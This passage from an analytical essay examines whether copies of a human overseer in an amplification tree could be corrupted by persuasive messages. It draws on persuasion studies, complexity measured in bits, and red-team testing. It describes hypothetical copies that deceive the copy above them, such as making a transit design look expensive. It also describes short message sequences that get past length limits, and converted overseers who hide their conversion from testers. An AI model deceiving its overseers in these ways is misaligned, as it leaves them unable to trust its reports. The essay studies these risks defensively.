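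All the teaching assistants who led the discussions on meat were vegetarians, so the students might have been following their example. *Yep, It Replicates!* (Schwitzgebel, 2021) summarises a second study that addressed this. Most of its instructors ate meat, and half of the students never heard about the film. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of these students' purchases, while it barely changed among other students at the university. Vegetarian instructors had no detectable advantage. Students who saw the film may have cut down more, from 30 to 21 per cent, but those who only read and talked also cut down, from 30 to 25 per cent.

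An article and an hour's discussion can change people's behaviour, at least for a while. In the first study, the effect seemed to last from several weeks to a few months. In a separate randomised trial that recorded more than 100,000 meals, students given information about meat and climate change cut their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points and showed no sign of going back over three years.

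It is less clear that anyone's values changed. Most of these students presumably disliked cruelty to animals before they read Rachels. The article gave them reasons to think that eating a burger conflicted with something they already cared about, and this change of opinion changed their goal. If so, the experiment shows that people can start behaving differently without changing their values.

The averages also don't show how the change was spread across students, which matters for a tree of copies. A fall from 52 to 45 per cent means that roughly one meat purchase in eight disappeared. Perhaps every student skipped meat one time in eight, in which case any exemplar would shift a little. Or perhaps one student in eight gave up meat and the rest carried on as before, in which case most exemplars wouldn't shift at all, but a few would shift completely, along with every copy made from them.

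### Stability over the years

Studies that question the same people over many years suggest that values are fairly stable. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, report that most scholars think people's value preferences settle in adolescence and change little afterwards, despite the folk wisdom that people grow more conservative with age. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* likewise summarises recent findings as showing that values are largely stable. When values do change, scholars think it is often because people are adjusting to a new setting or role. People also choose settings that suit them, so some of the values that a new career seems to produce may have been there before it began.

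This fits the experiments better than it might seem to. Most people hear arguments on all sides, and the effects may largely cancel out over a decade. Rokeach's message moved equality by about two places in a ranking of eighteen values, which a survey could easily miss. In the 1970 replication, students' rankings of individual values correlated at only 0.64 with their rankings three weeks later, and at 0.57 after six weeks. Since the longer gap made so little difference, most of the apparent movement was probably noise from asking people to rank eighteen desirable values.

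An overall correlation also cannot rule out rare conversions. Suppose that 4 per cent of the people in a survey replaced their values with a random new set, and the other 96 per cent never changed. With perfect measurement, the correlation between their old and new answers would fall only from 1 to about 0.96. Realistic measurement error would hide so small a drop, even though the 4 per cent are the people who matter for a large tree.

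The surveys suggest that if designers check the exemplar's values, ordinary life will probably not change them much over the next seven months. But a node reads something and answers within hours, much like the students who read two pages against equality and filled in a questionnaire straight afterwards. A change in values that would wear off within days can therefore still affect the node's answer.

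### What have AI systems persuaded people of?

In the experiments so far, everyone in a group read the same text. A language model can respond to what a particular reader thinks, and this seems to make a difference.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop persisted two months later. About a quarter of participants ended up below the middle of the belief scale. This was a surprise because many psychologists had thought such beliefs met deep personal needs and would resist evidence.

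Political views have proved somewhat harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by about ten points. The models persuaded people mostly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were inaccurate.

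Both experiments measured opinions. A voter can come to prefer a candidate because of a claim about her tax plan and still care about the same things as before. The models were also weaker than those of 2026, so the results may understate what a current system could do. Still, the experiments show that a short written conversation, without friends, rewards or threats, can change people's beliefs on matters they feel strongly about.

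### How far is a few points from bad faith?

Suppose one of the copies working on the transit question reads something that makes it care a little less about later generations, and it now prefers a discount rate of 2.5 per cent instead of 2. The savings from design B are then worth about 371 million, still more than the extra 300 million it costs to build. The rate would have to reach about 3.5 per cent to reverse the result. Small shifts like those in the experiments would change the tree's advice only where the decision was already close.

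But a tree makes many close decisions, and because the copies are identical, their small errors won't average out. A copy that had stopped answering in good faith would not be limited to 2.5 per cent.

People stop cooperating at a threshold, and a scale of opinions is a poor guide to how close someone is to it. If the exemplar's commitment to honest answers were 90 on a 100-point scale, and deceit began below 50, a shift of four or even ten points would not lead to deceit. But an average shift of four points could also mean that one person in ten moved by forty, enough to reach the threshold, while the rest did not move. The closest evidence on how many people cross a threshold comes from the Unification Church's workshops, where most people stopped well short of it, including some who had accepted much of the creed.

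However, a false opinion can corrupt a copy without changing its values. Suppose the transit copy reads a convincing but false account of a secret plan to use design B to clear thousands of poor families from their homes. Because it cares about the people of the city, it might decide to make B look expensive, which would make it corrupt by the working definition. Evidence about whether arguments change opinions is therefore directly relevant to the danger, and persuasion looks strongest in that evidence.

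What the copy does with its new opinion depends on whether it is committed to not deceiving a colleague, even for a good cause. A copy with that commitment could report the alleged plan, give its source, and let the copy above decide what to make of it. Rokeach, Maio and Schwitzgebel measured what people rank, rate and buy, but none of them tested whether arguments could persuade people to lie to the person they were working for.

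## How much exposure would it take?

Bernard, Maio and Olson's participants became less supportive of equality after reading a couple of pages. A copy in the tree might never see that much text at once, because the designers can limit the length of the messages that copies send each other. But a limit protects the exemplar only if it is shorter than the shortest text that would change their values, and nobody knows how long that text is.

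The philosopher who described adversarial questions compared a manifesto with a 280-character message, the maximum length of an ordinary Twitter post. If persuasive ideological arguments always need the length of a manifesto, nodes that exchange only short messages will never send each other such an argument. Making the case for a worldview is much harder in 280 characters than in a manifesto, but the philosopher was not confident that it was impossible.

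A commenter objected that the first 280 characters don't have to convert anyone on their own. They only have to lead the node above to ask questions whose answers continue the conversion. The commenter still thought converting someone in pieces would be difficult, but much less clearly implausible than doing it in 280 characters.

In the transit tree, suppose the copy comparing costs receives a figure for design B followed by the six words "Ask who owns the station land." This contains no argument, and an honest assistant might well write it, since land ownership affects costs. The copy asks and learns that a developer with friends in the city government owns most of the land. It asks how often such developers have influenced public works, and then what happened to the tenants. After a dozen questions it has read the equivalent of a pamphlet, although every copy that answered was honest and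 trying to help.

### Measuring a question in bits

Counting characters is a crude way to measure exposure, because some long questions are routine and some short ones are very strange. Christiano proposed measuring how hard it would be to come across a question by chance. Imagine asking him to pick a question at random, using any strategy that isn't actively malicious. He might type random characters, or think of an event in his life and ask about it. About half the time, he would think of some larger question and pick one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(*Q*) is the probability that this procedure produces the question *Q*, the complexity of *Q* is

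*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*)

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the chance of drawing the question. A question with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one with a one-in-a-million chance has about 20.

The question "How much does a tram line cost to maintain?" is an example, again with invented figures. Suppose 1,000 larger questions could lead to it, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn and each splitting into 16 subquestions. The procedure draws a subquestion half the time and then has a one-in-16 chance of picking this one. The probability is therefore at least 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ × 1/32, or about 3 in 100 million, which is 25 bits, compared with 30 bits for each larger question. The tram question is simpler because so many larger questions lead to it, regardless of how many words it takes to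 write down.

Christiano then considered how simple an attack could be, where an attack is a sequence of messages that stops someone from cooperating. He pictured the target as a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who had been briefed on every known danger. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

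The lower figure, 10⁸, is roughly what a small team could test. One person writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. Christiano suspected that people looking for dangerous questions would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as by chance, which would make the team's 2 million questions equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random ones. He said he would be surprised if the search found an attack on a careful overseer. The upper figure is only an intuition. Christiano also said that his definition of complexity could not be the right one and that he expected a better one to replace it.

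A large tree could be exposed even if testing found no attacks. If 100 million random questions contained no attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100 million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The twelve-level tree in the earlier model has 244 million nodes on its lowest level, so at that rate about seven of them would be exposed to an attack.

It would be safer to let nodes see only inputs that someone has tested. Low-bandwidth oversight does this by restricting the question each node receives and the replies it reads to a limited set. A program with an accurate copy of the exemplar could plausibly check every input in a set of 10⁸, but checking 10³⁰ inputs at a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years.

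### How many words is that?

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts the two figures into lengths of text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ phrases correspond to a length of seven and a half words. Saunders gives the range as two to seven words. But the calculation counts every combination, including nonsense such as "tram whereas", and real sentences are far more predictable.

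Shannon measured that predictability in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by asking people to guess a text one letter at a time. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 characters right on the first try. A letter the reader can guess carries little information, and Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter once the reader has enough context. A later statistical model, built on 583 million words, gave an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character.

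At one bit per character, a 280-character message carries about 280 bits. There would be around 10⁸⁴ ordinary English messages of that length, far more than the 10³⁰ that worried Christiano. A message limited to 100 bits could have about 100 characters, or 18 words, and one limited to 27 bits could have only about five words.

Saunders also gives a much more generous range of 10 to 38 words for "typical english text". This implies about 2.6 bits per word, or only half a bit per character. Saunders probably used a per-letter figure as a per-word one. Working from the frequencies of single words, Shannon calculated that English has 11.82 bits per word, then divided this by the average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per letter. Dividing 26.6 and 99.7 bits by 2.62 gives 10 and 38, exactly Saunders's range.

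| Unit of text | Bits per unit | Units in 10⁸ possibilities | Units in 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word chosen freely from 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 | 7.5 |
| English word, judged by its frequency alone | 11.8 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| English word in context, at one bit per character | 5.5 | 4.8 | 18 |
| English word, as Saunders's range implies | 2.6 | 10 | 38 |

The philosopher's essay credits Saunders with reporting Christiano's view that inputs are guaranteed safe up to about six common English words. Saunders gives no six-word figure, and the nearest is a range of two to seven words. The top of that range corresponds to the number of inputs that Christiano thought probably unsafe, so six words chosen freely from 10,000, with 10²⁴ possibilities, would be well inside the uncertain zone. To have only 10⁸ six-word phrases, the vocabulary would have to shrink to about 22 words. An ordinary six-word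 English sentence carries about 33 bits, only slightly above the safe figure of 10⁸ inputs. Six words may therefore be a reasonable rule of thumb, but "guaranteed" is much stronger than anything Christiano said about 10⁸.

All of these conversions wrongly treat µ as the frequency of ordinary text. Propaganda and advertising are common in ordinary text, but µ leaves out malicious ways of choosing a question. A slogan written to inflame people could therefore be rarer under µ than in print. A long but routine question about tram maintenance could also have fewer bits than a short, peculiar one.

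A short message can also remind the reader of a long argument they already know. Peter Singer compared ignoring a distant famine with walking past a drowning child, and "Remember Singer's argument about drowning children" is only six words. A philosophically minded exemplar could easily think of that message, so it would take fairly few bits under µ, yet it might remind the exemplar of everything they had ever read on the subject. This is less alarming than a new argument, because the exemplar had presumably already considered Singer's when the designers checked the exemplar's values.

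The philosopher found it very hard to see how six words could corrupt a thoughtful researcher. Readers might test this by recalling how long the last argument that changed their mind on a moral question was, and how long the shortest one was. Most people will probably think of a book, or at least an essay. But they may give too much credit to the book and too little to the remark that made them pick it up. A short remark can also complete a change that years of reading began, in which case its length would be a poor measure of the total exposure.

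### Several safe messages in a row

The commenter's objection has a counterpart in Christiano's definition, which treats an attack as a sequence of messages, so the relevant complexity is that of the whole sequence. Suppose every message comes from a tested set of 10⁸ messages. A node that reads four of them could see any of 10³² sequences, which is more than the figure that worried Christiano. Testing each message separately would not test any of those sequences.

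This exaggerates the danger in an honest exchange. When the cost copy asks who owns the station land, the facts largely determine the reply, so the reply adds few bits to the sequence. Only a corrupt assistant could pick freely among the possible replies.

But if most of the steps come from the exemplar's own curiosity, then the six words about station land are a simple attack in Christiano's sense. Many lines of enquiry would lead to them, and a large tree would probably contain something similar. Testers should find it too, provided they let the exemplar ask follow-up questions and read the answers. If they stopped after the first message, they would miss the attack, because the six words look harmless on their own.

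### What doses have experiments measured?

No experiment has measured how many words it takes to make a researcher answer in bad faith, but there is now good evidence on how the length and form of a message affect people's political opinions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, before and after an AI model tried to persuade them. Some people read a single 200-word message, which moved them by 6 or 7 points. Others had a conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average and moved them about 3 points further than the message did.

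Much of the effect seemed to come from information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points. Psychological techniques did worse. For example, appealing to a person's existing moral outlook was less effective than the instruction simply to be persuasive, and adapting the case to the individual added less than half a point.

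These results favour the philosopher's view of short messages, since six words can hold at most one claim. If the relationship were linear, moving someone by 50 points would take about 170 claims. Extrapolating that far isn't justified, because the average conversation contained only 5.6 claims and the relationship is a correlation between conditions. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would use 22 claims, nearly a third of them inaccurate, and move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start.

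The models don't seem to have succeeded because of false claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the tree, a limit on message length might therefore have to guard against true but one-sided information from an honest copy.

### A test with short replies

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came close to testing the commenter's objection. It set AI models against people who included champion debaters. The debaters had weeks of notice, could research the issues and received bonuses for doing well, but the models were still more persuasive. The researchers suspected that the models did better because they could produce so much text so quickly. In one condition, they restricted a model to human length and speed, with replies of about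 51 words that each took about a minute and a half to arrive. Without the restriction, the models' replies averaged 294 words.

The restricted model tried to persuade people in a series of messages of about 51 words, or 280 characters, which is about as long as a post on Twitter. The restriction reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters whom the researchers had coached. But those debaters still moved people by nearly 10 points.

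| What people received | Approximate words from the AI | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 200 | 6 to 7 points |
| Conversation with replies of about 51 words | 330 | about 10 points |
| Conversation with replies of about 294 words | 1,900 | about 14 points |

The word counts for the conversations are the length of a reply multiplied by the number of turns. The first row comes from the earlier study, which used different models and a different control group, so only the other two rows are closely comparable. They show strongly diminishing returns, since the restricted model used about a sixth of the words and kept about 70 per cent of the effect. The later study doesn't separate the effect of shorter replies from that of slower ones, which gave people more time to think of objections.

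So the commenter was right that a limit on each message doesn't prevent gradual persuasion, at least about policies. Short messages reduced the effect, but by a much smaller proportion than they reduced the number of words. The tree is safer than this experiment in one way, because the nodes that answer a copy's follow-up questions are normally trying to inform it, whereas the restricted model chose each reply to advance a goal. To reproduce the experiment, a node would have to keep putting its questions to a corrupt assistant, or ask questions whose honest answers all happened to support the same conclusion.

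In the same study, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. These people changed their opinions, not necessarily their values, but a few hours in the locked wing would leave time for a dozen such conversations.

The nodes will in practice be AI models, so how models respond to message length also matters. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested models persuading each other and found that longer messages made the receiving model less likely to keep its original position, especially on questions with an objective answer. It also cautions that very long messages can weaken the effect. A faithful imitation should respond to length as the exemplar does, but an unfaithful one might respond more like these models.

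### Does repeated exposure add up?

A dozen conversations would be much more dangerous than one if their effects simply added together. The evidence so far suggests that they don't.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people rated how far they accepted an AI system's case after each of five turns. In the control condition, acceptance rose after the first turn but did not change significantly between consecutive late turns. Acceptance rose immediately when a second AI system in the conversation said it had been persuaded. This is worrying for a tree of copies, because a node would be reading a message as short as "I checked this and it convinced me" from a copy with the same judgement and training.

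*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026) reports a field experiment over a much longer period. An AI assistant covertly argued for or against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, while people used it for their own purposes. For many participants, the subject rarely or never came up. Even after the researchers adjusted for this, the effect was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, less than a third of their estimate for a single persuasive conversation.

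The researchers also estimated how much persuasion each person was likely to receive. They took conversations from the four weeks before the persuasion began, replayed them to an assistant with the persuasive instructions, and counted how often it raised the subject. People predicted to receive more persuasion showed no larger effect. But everyone's exposure was low, so the result can't rule out a larger effect from heavy exposure.

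This is the most encouraging evidence for the tree, because a node, like these participants, is busy with another task when it comes across an argument. But the participants hadn't asked about basic income, whereas the cost copy in the transit example asked about the station land. The effect was also somewhat larger among people who already trusted the platform, and a node has good reason to trust its assistants.

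Researchers still have little data on how opinions change over many conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) criticises most studies for measuring attitude change only once, at the end. Its dataset follows the same people through several sessions and contains more than 30,000 conversational turns. This data may eventually show whether some people's opinions keep changing after the average opinion has levelled off.

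How long a persuasive effect lasts matters less for a node, which will have answered long before the effect fades, than for the human overseer who supplies the training examples. In the first of the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. An overseer who returns for another session could therefore still be influenced by the last one.

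Suppose one session a month moved the overseer by 10 points, 40 per cent of any shift remained a month later, and the effects added up. The total shift would be 10 points after the first session, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and would level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. Weekly sessions would raise the limit, because less of each shift would fade between sessions. The field experiment suggests that real effects add up less than this, but the designers would be wise to check the overseer's values during training as well as before it.

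### The shortest message for one person

The shortest exposure in these experiments was 200 words. At one bit per character, this is about 1,100 bits, eleven times the amount Christiano considered probably unsafe. The experiments therefore provide almost no direct evidence about messages of five to eighteen words, the range in dispute.

Testing shorter messages on the public would not settle the matter either, because an average can hide a rare conversion. Suppose a six-word message moved one reader in 500 by 80 points on a 100-point scale and had no effect on anyone else. The average shift would be 0.16 points. If opinions were as spread out as they often are on such a scale, an experiment with 1,000 readers and 1,000 controls would have a margin of error of about 2 points. Researchers would find no detectable effect, even if the exemplar were someone the message would convert.

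An experiment also tests only a few of the possible messages, usually typical ones. The shortest text that would convert a given person could be far more persuasive than a typical message of the same length, because it would be the best result from an enormous search.

The *Science* study included a small search of this kind. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Choosing the best of 12 makes any particular reply at most 12 times as likely as before, so it adds at most 3.6 bits of selection per turn, or about 25 bits over seven turns. That is close to the 27 bits that Christiano considered fairly safe. For the open-source models in the study, the selection raised the average effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6.

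That is a modest gain, and it fits Christiano's judgement about the lower figure. But the search was limited because the second model had learned what worked on thousands of different people, so it could only pick what suited a typical reader, and because it picked one reply at a time without planning ahead. The candidates also came from models that were already trying to persuade, so the chosen replies were more than 25 bits away from an innocent random question. No one has measured what 100 bits of selection aimed at a single person would achieve.

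Such a search is impossible with a human because each message changes the reader before the next one arrives. Testers with an accurate copy could avoid this by restoring it to its original state after every attempt. They would end up with a list of the messages most likely to convert the exemplar, and anyone who obtained that list could use it against the tree.

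## Would choosing the overseer carefully reduce the risk?

Messages that would convert one researcher might not convert another, so the designers can look for a person whom very few messages would convert. Every copy in the tree would then share that person's resistance.

The philosopher who described adversarial questions relied heavily on careful choice of the overseer to deal with ideological arguments. The designers only need one person on whom such arguments don't work, and they can also warn that person to watch for anything that might change their values.

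Christiano would also brief the researcher and test whether any question could make them stop cooperating. A red team, people who attack a system before its enemies do, would write 2 million questions a year in search of one that worked. If they found any, Christiano suspected that the designers could strengthen the overseer against them.

Some evidence suggests that choosing the overseer carefully would help. Bernard, Maio and Olson's participants held on to the value of equality better after rehearsing arguments for it, so briefing the overseer probably helps. Most people are hard to convert even without a briefing. The Unification Church, for example, failed to convert most of its overnight guests. The designers can also choose someone who is much harder to convert than a person picked at random.

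Choosing the overseer carefully could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a typical researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of converting on any given question, and the tree handles a billion questions. The expected number of conversions is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or 1,000. If the designers find someone whose chance is one in a hundred million, the expected number falls to 10 without using any extra computing power.

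An expected ten conversions is still too many if a single one can spread up the tree. If conversions were independent, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 22,000. But a person who rarely converts on reading a question is presumably also harder to convert through an assistant's answer, so choosing the overseer carefully should also slow the spread.

### What would a clean test record show?

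To make this choice, the designers have to tell a one-in-a-hundred-million person from a one-in-a-million person. Suppose the red team tries 2 million questions on a candidate and none of them works. If the candidate's true chance of converting is *p* per question, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)²’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰

This probability drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.5 in a million. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. So even after a perfect year of testing, the candidate could still be no better than the typical researcher in the example.

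| True chance of converting per question | Chance of a clean record in 2 million tests | Expected conversions in a billion questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | almost none | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 14% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 82% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 98% | 10 |

The test is good at removing bad candidates but can't reliably rank those who pass. If the designers tested twenty typical researchers, they should expect two or three to pass by luck. To show that a candidate's failure rate was below one in a hundred million, they would need 300 million tests without a failure, which would take 150 years of work.

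Christiano would answer that the red team searches for attacks deliberately rather than drawing questions at random. But the value of the test then depends on how much faster a deliberate search finds attacks, and that multiplier is only a guess. By his own estimate, the team's 2 million questions could be equivalent to anywhere from 20 million random ones, which is far too few, to 2 billion, which is more than enough.

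The multiplier also applies only to the kinds of attack the team can write. If an overseer withstands questions from ten clever people, that is weak evidence that they would withstand questions that come up deep in a tree, on subjects nobody has thought about for long. It is even weaker evidence that they would withstand messages a rival AI found by searching.

Somebody also has to read the questions. At 30 seconds each, 2 million questions would take one reader about ten years. Christiano pointed out that the team needs to test only the questions that look like attacks, which might make the reading manageable. But then the team must recognise a dangerous question before testing it, and they would probably miss the six words about who owns the station land. An accurate copy of the exemplar could read everything, but no such copy exists until the designers have chosen an exemplar and trained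 on their answers. The initial choice would therefore have to rest on a much smaller test. Christiano also suggested mixing the attacks in with the questions used to collect training data, so testing could continue after the choice.

Testers could also miss a conversion, because an overseer who has stopped answering in good faith has a motive to finish the test as though nothing had happened. If the testers caught only half of all conversions and detected none, the limit would be 3 in a million instead of 1.5.

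### Are some people harder to persuade?

Since testing is slow, it would help to know which people to test. However, research by the political scientist Alexander Coppock suggests that a resistant group would be hard to find. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues from many randomised experiments that even groups which disagree bitterly move in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when they read the same information. For example, arguments for immigration slightly raise support for it among both opponents and supporters, so the gap between the two groups stays about the same.

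In one experiment, five newspaper opinion pieces moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved by similar amounts. The researchers ran the experiment on a sample of elites as well as on ordinary online workers.

Coppock argues mainly against the belief that people become more committed to their views when they meet evidence against their side. Psychologists had reported this kind of backlash since the 1970s, but Coppock attributes those findings to weak research designs. If Coppock is right, the designers can't count on an exemplar's strong commitment to keep arguments from changing their values. A person who cares passionately about the people of the city would probably still care a little less after reading a good argument for doing so.

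These are group averages, though, and they concern policies, not values. Such experiments can't easily identify unusually resistant individuals, because nobody can observe what the same reader would have thought without the article.

Hackenburg and colleagues divided the people their AI models tried to persuade into 49 subgroups by demographics, politics and psychology. The models significantly outperformed human persuaders in 45 of them. Their advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively much. This difference doesn't show whether a group was hard for both models and humans to persuade. Still, knowing the subject seems to protect people only modestly against whatever makes AI unusually persuasive.

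Intelligence may not provide much protection either. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already thinks. They concluded in 2013 that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence. A brilliant exemplar would therefore be about as likely as anyone else to judge an argument too leniently when it fit their existing views. This matters because an argument aimed at a conscientious researcher would probably begin with something the researcher already believes.

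A more promising trait is "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and facts, then let them discuss five with an adviser for up to five minutes each. Some of the AI advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. People with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best. Flattery was the tactic that most distinguished successful persuaders.

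The designers could screen for this trait with a questionnaire, which seems sensible. But the first experiment tested undergraduates on a physics puzzle, where nothing they cared about was at stake. Someone who enjoys thinking hard may also follow a long, strange argument about ethics to its end when others would lose interest.

The same experiments suggest that experience with a bad adviser isn't enough to make people wary. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently wrong adviser only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the consistently right one. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent. A node gets no such feedback, least of all on questions of value. A red team could provide it during preparation by telling the overseer after each exercise which messages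 were attacks, and this might help more than the briefing.

Professional habits of checking can also backfire. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, the model produced more statistics to support it, and when they pressed further, it apologised and flattered them but kept the same conclusion. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants gave in, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the study is weak evidence of how persuadable consultants are. But it shows that an overseer who keeps questioning a suspicious answer may receive more persuasion than one who doesn't.

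### Does moral training help?

We might expect philosophers, more than people in any other profession, to have stable moral judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 similarly educated people from other fields. They asked about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one case, someone flips a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In another, someone pushes a hiker into its path to save the five.

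Most people think pushing is worse than flipping the switch. People who judged the switch first rated flipping it 3.2 on average on a seven-point scale of badness, while those who had just judged the push, or a version with a trapdoor, rated it 4.2. The order shouldn't matter, since both groups read the same description of the switch, but it affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases equally bad when the switch came first, and 56 per cent when it came second.

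Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disease or nuclear accident and a gamble that might save all or none. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 32 per cent of philosophers and 43 per cent of the other academics chose the gamble. When the same outcomes were described in terms of deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers and 83 per cent of the other academics did.

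The researchers expected some kind of expertise to reduce these effects, and they tried hard to find one that did. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording influenced them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they already had a stable opinion. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the findings on order.

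This bears on the philosopher's plan to warn the exemplar, because the people in the reflection group had something close to a warning and many of them already knew about the effect, but it still influenced their answers. In the transit tree, a copy might have to judge whether the city may demolish twelve homes to build a station. Its answer could depend on whether it had just considered a harsher case or a milder one, and every copy that considered the questions in the same order would lean the same way.

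But a one-point shift on a puzzle case is much less serious than bad faith. A person's values also seem closer to the general principles they endorse than to their verdicts on particular cases, and the evidence on whether those principles shift is mixed. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the order of the cases affected philosophers' support for general principles. Support for the doctrine of double effect, the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, was 62 per cent with one order and 46 per cent with the other. In the later study the figures were 62 and 59 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the choice of cases in that study did affect support for another principle. Of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32 per cent said that harming someone face to face is morally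 better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about the push.

So a philosophy degree is not a useful qualification for an overseer, at least for reducing this risk. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how choices are presented to people, or training people with feedback, might help more than expertise.

### Forecasters who barely moved

Some careful people do seem very hard to persuade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in those threats, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of predicting world events. The specialists were more pessimistic, most of all about AI. Participants discussed the threats for four months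 and had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's went from 25 to 20 per cent. These small changes weren't all due to argument. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk.

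Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the participants hadn't misunderstood each other. At first sight, they are the people the designers want as overseers.

This is hard to reconcile with Coppock's finding that nearly everyone's views move a little. One difference is that people who read an opinion piece on tax have often given the subject little thought, and nobody argues the other side. The forecasters had allies and a stock of counterarguments, and had probably met the main arguments before. If that explains why their views held steady, the steadiness might not carry over to the tree. Two levels down, the material at a node may be about soil mechanics or the history of municipal bonds, subjects on which the exemplar is an amateur with no counterarguments.

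The forecasters also resisted arguments from the other side, but an exemplar has to resist bad arguments for their own side too. Karger and colleagues find the stalemate less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. Such people would hold firm against an opponent but might readily accept a bad argument for their own position. Neither study tested this. The designers could test it by having the red team write flawed arguments for views the candidate already holds.

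### Would a resistant person have the right values?

A red team measures whether a person's values change but not what those values are, so the candidate whose values change least might be a fanatic.

The designers would also check the candidate's values, and they could do this more thoroughly than with a new AI system because they can look at decades of conduct and talk to former colleagues. But each extra requirement leaves fewer candidates. Suppose one researcher in a hundred is resistant enough to persuasion, one in ten has values the designers would accept, and the traits are unrelated. Then one in a thousand qualifies. If only 500 people have the skills and would take the job, more likely than not, none of them will qualify.

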